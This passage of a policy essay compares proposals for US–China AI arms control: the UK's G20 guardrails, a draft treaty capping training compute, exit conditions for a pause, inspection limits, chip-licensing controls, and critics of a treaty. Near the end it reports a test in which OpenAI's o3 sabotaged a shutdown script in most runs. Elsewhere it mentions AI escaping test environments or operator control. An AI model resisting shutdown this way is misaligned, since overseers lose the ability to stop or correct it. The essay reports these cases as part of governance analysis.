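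The G20 has already taken a position contrary to Burnham's. In September, under the American presidency, ministers endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which favour existing rules for each industry and voluntary cooperation between countries. Under the principles, governments should consider what people lose when a technology arrives late. In their G20 statement, the ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". The statement contains nothing about human control of AI, incident reports or outside checks on developers. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said all 20 countries agreed to it, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

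Beneficial use is the easiest of Burnham's guardrails to agree on, since every government wants better medicine and the September statement is largely about spreading AI's benefits. Keeping AI away from people who would misuse it is harder, because the United States and China have not agreed on what to do about models that anyone can download.

Incident reporting has a more promising start because Washington and Beijing already plan a channel for it. A British standard could supply the missing definition of an incident. It might, for example, require developers to report within a set number of hours any AI system that escapes its test environment. The two governments could accept such a definition without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. They would find it harder to promise public reports, as Burnham proposes, because a report might embarrass a leading company or reveal a military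 project.

Independent checks would require a new understanding between Washington and Beijing. American companies keep their best models closed, so outsiders need their permission to examine them in depth. Chinese companies release many of theirs openly, and foreign experts can test those without permission. A rule that treated both countries equally would therefore require more access from American companies, unless it also covered the models that Chinese companies keep private. The two governments would also have to agree on who counts as independent. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, but Beijing may not regard an institute run by a close American ally as neutral.

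Britain's influence is limited in other ways. In September, Burnham presented the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). But a few American and Chinese companies produce almost all the most advanced AI, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Britain cannot be sure of access to it. Burnham also wants international agreement before he introduces a dedicated British law on AI (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). This avoids passing rules that a later agreement might contradict, but it means Britain is asking others for commitments it has not yet written into its own law.

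Human control has the widest support in principle and may be the hardest guardrail to put into practice. Xi endorses it, and Biden and Trump each reached an understanding with him about it, at least for some military decisions. The Geneva talks show that countries can support human control and still disagree widely about what it means, even for a drone, which people already know how to switch off. For more powerful AI, the difficulty is also technical. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

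A government that took the first guardrail literally would have to stop its companies from building any system they could not show how to control. This would probably rule out the self-improving AI that Burnham calls a tipping point, which is also where Hendrycks and Khoja would draw their red line. The compact proposal does not include such a limit.

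## A draft treaty against superintelligence, and the alternatives to it

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), that includes the kind of limit Burnham's compact leaves out. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country, partly because members could buy AI chips and outsiders generally could not.

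### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they limit the computing that goes into it. During training, chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust the model. The main limits are totals of these operations, and the unit for groups of chips is the H100, an AI chip from Nvidia:

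| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Only with approved methods, and with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
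| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared sites that inspectors monitor |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with unmonitored chips could do small projects but would struggle to reach the banned level. Companies used more computation than that for many models in 2025. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

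A limit on computing would not hold for long by itself, because the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, according to an estimate Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could train it in nine days instead of two years. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

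Governments would have 120 days to gather their larger groups of chips into declared sites. Inspectors there would use cameras and power meters, and would rerun samples of the declared work to check whether operators had described it honestly. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch them off. To check the research ban, inspectors would interview scientists and place auditors in some laboratories, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. This is more feasible than it sounds because, by the draft's rough estimate, the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check such a ban, but leaves open which research a treaty should prohibit.

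A medium-sized secret site would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. The low limit gives some protection, because the same chips would need more than three years for a run a hundred times larger, but that protection would weaken if secret research continued.

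### Two vetoes and a right to attack

An Executive Council would govern the coalition, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. Both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The vetoes would keep either power from turning the coalition against the other, but they also leave a serious gap in inspections. A surprise inspection needs the council's consensus, so if American spies suspected a secret Chinese data centre, China could block the visit. Baruch tried to close a similar gap in 1946 by removing the veto over punishment.

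Scher and colleagues rely on force instead. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions". That member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but could go as far as cyberattacks or air strikes on data centres. The other members promise in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

The draft treaty is close to mutual assured AI malfunction, with the red lines written down. Its limit of 10²⁴ operations is much clearer than Hendrycks and Khoja's red line of fully automated AI research. But the promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. If American missiles hit a data centre near Shanghai, Chinese leaders would have to accept Washington's judgement of the evidence to keep it, while deciding whether a war had started.

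### What the two governments would already have to believe

Before signing, leaders in Washington and Beijing would need to hold most of these beliefs:

- Superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, including the country that built it.
- The danger justifies giving up many of the benefits of more capable AI. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be enough.
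- Nobody can tell how close is too close, so it is better to stop below the level that AI has already reached.
- Each side could discover the other's cheating in time to stop it.
- Foreign inspectors would not learn so much that they became a greater danger than the AI.
- The terms are fair.

The last belief would be difficult for both countries. The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It would also have to abandon most of its limits on selling AI chips to China, because the draft presumes that members may trade chips with each other. Washington could keep blocking sales of chipmaking machines, because those would need the council's consensus. The research ban would also stop Chinese engineers from developing better ways to make chips, which Beijing could see as a freeze on its weakest industry.

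Scher and colleagues say that neither government is worried enough to sign. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) published the proposal again in July 2026 and still found no political will for it. They believe leaders who understood the danger would act. This is the strictest form of the RAND claim, in which belief has to come before agreement. But the 2025 draft also outlines a route that starts with transparency and confidence-building, so governments might acquire some of these beliefs during that process.

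The draft lets people go on running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. That assumption has already become weaker. If coding agents now have the crucial role that Rendall and colleagues describe, a country could obey the training limits while its existing models searched for better methods. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models were doing as well as which ones companies were training. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be harder and might become impossible.

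### Agreeing on when to start again

The draft suggests that the coalition could lift its limits after researchers had spent years solving safety problems and experts agreed that their methods worked. It also mentions controls on misuse and a single, closely monitored global AI project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments would choose among such conditions. The arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey offer little guidance, since none specifies what would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end.

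Finke expects governments to judge a condition by four standards. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition holds only when AI development has become safe enough. Next comes sovereignty, or how much freedom each country keeps to change its mind. Governments would also want to verify easily that someone had met the condition, and they would prefer conditions that had worked in earlier treaties. Finke grades the main candidates as follows:

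| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Ease of verification | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of years has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events lead a country to withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and public preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

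Some of these conditions would be open to manipulation. A company that wanted the ban to continue could cause an incident, and a country whose participation in the global project was required could prolong the treaty by staying out.

Accuracy is difficult because governments would have to agree on why they had stopped. If one government feared mass unemployment and another feared extinction, they would accept different evidence that the danger had passed. They could therefore agree to the same limit on training and find out years later that their reasons were incompatible.

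Finke would postpone this argument. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on ozone but would put the limits first.

This would let governments sign with much less shared understanding than Scher and colleagues require. But a government that wanted to resume could refuse every proposal and wait for the treaty to end. Finke notes that companies expecting a fixed time limit to expire could spend that time preparing to speed up.

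Finke and the institute's draft also treat early withdrawal differently. Finke would let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing country must hand over or disable all its larger groups of chips. That country would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms make it much harder to cheat by withdrawing, but they could also deter governments from joining. Laird's allies accepted the ABM Treaty partly because it was easy to leave.

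### How a lead turns into time

The size of the American lead affects which exit condition both sides could accept. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Finke argues that if the lead were larger and the United States cared most about safety, the signatories could choose a more accurate condition even if it were harder to verify. With a lead of only months, the United States has less time to argue over whether AI has become safe.

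Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a lead protects a country that stops advancing. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it catches up. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to reach a leader that has stopped. If the follower is cheating on a joint pause, the leader has roughly that long to find out and respond.

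The time shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips and a secret project started later would move faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. Deterring it then takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than restraint is worth to one of the countries. Gan's example gives these results:

| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
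| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also carry out verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not predict a date. Gan assumes, for instance, that unrestrained development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a government that thought the risk much lower would presumably pay for less monitoring. But the mechanism is a problem for anyone who wants a long pause. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario's central proposal as a "verified slowdown", and according to Gan it includes a complete pause from 2035 to 2040, which at sixty months is nearly twice the longest period in the table. Negotiators could lengthen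 these periods by limiting the supply of chips, and the institute's draft lets the council cap yearly production.

A follower that starts six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. The United States can most safely stop while it is well ahead, but that is when China has the least reason to accept a freeze. If China draws level, the terms look fairer, but each side has less time to catch the other cheating.

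### Why inspectors might learn too much

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think inspection is the main obstacle. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

Countries use ships for both trade and war, but warships have usually looked different from cargo ships, so a rival can count the warships from a distance. The purpose of a nuclear plant is harder to judge, since it can supply power stations or bombs. But nuclear plants are a small, separate part of the economy, and inspecting one reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

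AI combines the difficulties, because the same software can guide a delivery drone or an attack drone, and companies and armies use it for almost everything. Inspectors who see only the outside of a data centre will miss military work that a government has disguised as civilian. If they examine the algorithms, the training data and how the armed forces use them, they may discover trade secrets and military weaknesses. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore be too revealing for a government to allow, which puts AI in the "dead zone" for arms control.

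The institute's draft avoids part of this problem. It limits large training runs whatever their purpose, so inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is for a hospital or an army. But inspectors would still see secrets, because a developer would have to show the coalition all its code and data before a medium-sized training run. Scher and colleagues propose keeping this material on site and giving foreigners less access to sensitive military facilities, but those facilities are also where a government could cheat most easily.

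### A cartel to keep military AI visible

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel that would keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI itself. Rivals could then see what they face and perhaps agree to limit particular weapons.

They point out that governments have made weapons easier to recognise before, for other reasons. In the early 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. Over the next decade the superpowers moved their missiles into hardened silos in remote places, to help them survive an attack, but kept launching satellites from pads above ground, which made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart.

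The cartel would create such differences deliberately. Besides the watermarks and separate hardware described earlier, its members might require military AI to record its reasoning for auditors to check. They would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes inspections a condition of nuclear trade. Companies would have reason to join even if they disliked the rules. American chemical firms, for example, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

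A cartel would need less shared understanding than the institute's treaty in one respect, because its members could disagree about whether superintelligence might kill everyone, as long as each preferred visible weapons to hidden ones. But Vaynman and Volpe say in a note that a cartel also requires that reaching artificial general intelligence first would not give a country the means to eliminate its rivals, and that cheating would bring only small or brief advantages. Members would therefore have to believe that they could survive coming second, which is close to Fearon's view. A government that expected the winner to dominate the others could not safely join, although it might sign a treaty if it also expected the winner to lose control of its AI.

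The proposed watermarks also have a practical weakness. An army that wanted to hide an AI weapon could leave out the mark and its software would look civilian, so inspectors would still have to examine the weapons. Even a cartel that worked perfectly would leave its members free to race to superintelligence.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Hardware measures may provide some of the assurance that inspectors cannot give without learning secrets. A chip could report its location and roughly what kind of work it is doing without revealing the model. Slowing the connections between chips could also help, because training in 2025 required much faster connections than running a finished model did. A data centre with slow connections could still run models for users but could not easily train a large new one.

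Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand secret cheating by a government. Less secure versions might be ready in months. Replacing the world's chips would take longer, though they think engineers could retrofit existing chips in a year or two if the coalition already knew where those chips were. Until the controls were in place, a treaty would depend on having inspectors on site.

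A stronger system would make each chip stop working unless several governments regularly renewed its licence. If China left the treaty, the United States could let the licences for Chinese chips lapse, and China could do the same to American chips. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's data centres, but they leave such measures out of their draft. Finke assumes that no such system exists and so expects governments to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

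With shared licences, a government would not need to know whether its rival sincerely feared superintelligence, because it could stop the rival's chips either way. But it could also use that power in other disputes. If American hospitals, banks and armed forces depended on AI, China could threaten to shut it down during a crisis over Taiwan. The threat would be less attractive if Washington could reply in kind, but the two countries would then be vulnerable to each other in a new way. Both would also have to trust the engineering. Chinese officials would suspect hidden American controls in a chip designed by an American company, and they would need some way to examine it.

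### The case against an AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China supports AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. Their essay for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, contends that a treaty with equal rules would restrain only the United States, because American law would make companies there obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party could ensure that Chinese companies did not.

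Detecting cheating might not help. Between the world wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. An American president who discovered a secret Chinese data centre could face a similar choice between accepting the violation and risking war.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that AI is the wrong kind of thing to count and cap like a weapon. The same model might help a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist in one day, and an inspector counting equipment couldn't tell these uses apart. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They would rather deny China the inputs to advanced AI, such as chips, chipmaking machines and access to cloud computing, while the United States moves as fast as possible. They cite estimates that control of these inputs could last five to ten years.

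The counting argument is weaker against the institute's draft than against a treaty on AI weapons, because chips are physical objects and limits on training apply regardless of a model's purpose. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where the chips are. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, some restricted chips will also get past export controls.

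They could answer that China hiding chips during a treaty would be worse than chips slipping past export controls, because the United States keeps advancing under export controls but would have stopped under a treaty. This is their best argument, and it is persuasive to anyone who thinks falling behind is more dangerous than superintelligence.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's argument about cheating. The Soviet Union also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow later admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. So even a determined cheat runs a real risk of being caught when its rival can see what it is doing. Dodge and Hochberg also assume that China would join a treaty only to gain an advantage, but a Chinese government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would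 have little reason to build it in secret.

Some of their own evidence supports the same conclusion. In one test they describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that AI is, in layman's terms, developing "a mind of its own", and that stopping its spread is therefore very important. But the same danger exists in American laboratories, and moving as fast as possible would leave less time to deal with it.

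### Reducing the danger without a treaty

Sheehan (2026) shares the doubts about a treaty but still wants the US and Chinese governments to talk. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a July essay for the Carnegie Endowment, he writes that binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now". Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he favours parallel action, in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons.

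Talks would help both countries do this better by letting them compare ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape its operator's control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build more capable AI, so Sheehan would share only methods that mostly improve safety. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to use it. The United States could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

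Sheehan wants each of the two governments to become confident that the other understands the technology and its risks. He does not expect them to trust each other's intentions. Officials can easily claim to take a danger seriously, but a long technical discussion often shows whether anyone in their government has studied it. Such a discussion does not prove that the government will act.

People who want a treaty worry about the delay. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, three years of better algorithms would cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 27, and governments would also have many more chips to find. Sheehan accepts that parallel action might not be enough, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. By then, a treaty like the institute's draft might be much harder to verify.

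Parallel action could still create part of the understanding that a treaty needs. Technical talks might show each government that the other fears a race too, but national rules might be more convincing than anything officials say in a meeting. If Beijing delayed a leading Chinese model because it had failed a safety test, Americans would learn that China was willing to hold back its own developers for the sake of safety. Sheehan insists that China should not offer safety measures in exchange for looser export controls. He does not mention that such a sacrifice is better evidence of what a government believes when the government gets nothing in return.

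Such rules would also give governments the testers and records needed to enforce a treaty at home. Several of the first steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, such as a hotline and research on secure chips, would fit into Sheehan's plan. The two approaches differ once safety requires a country to give up a lead it wants to keep, because under parallel action its rival has not promised to stop as well.
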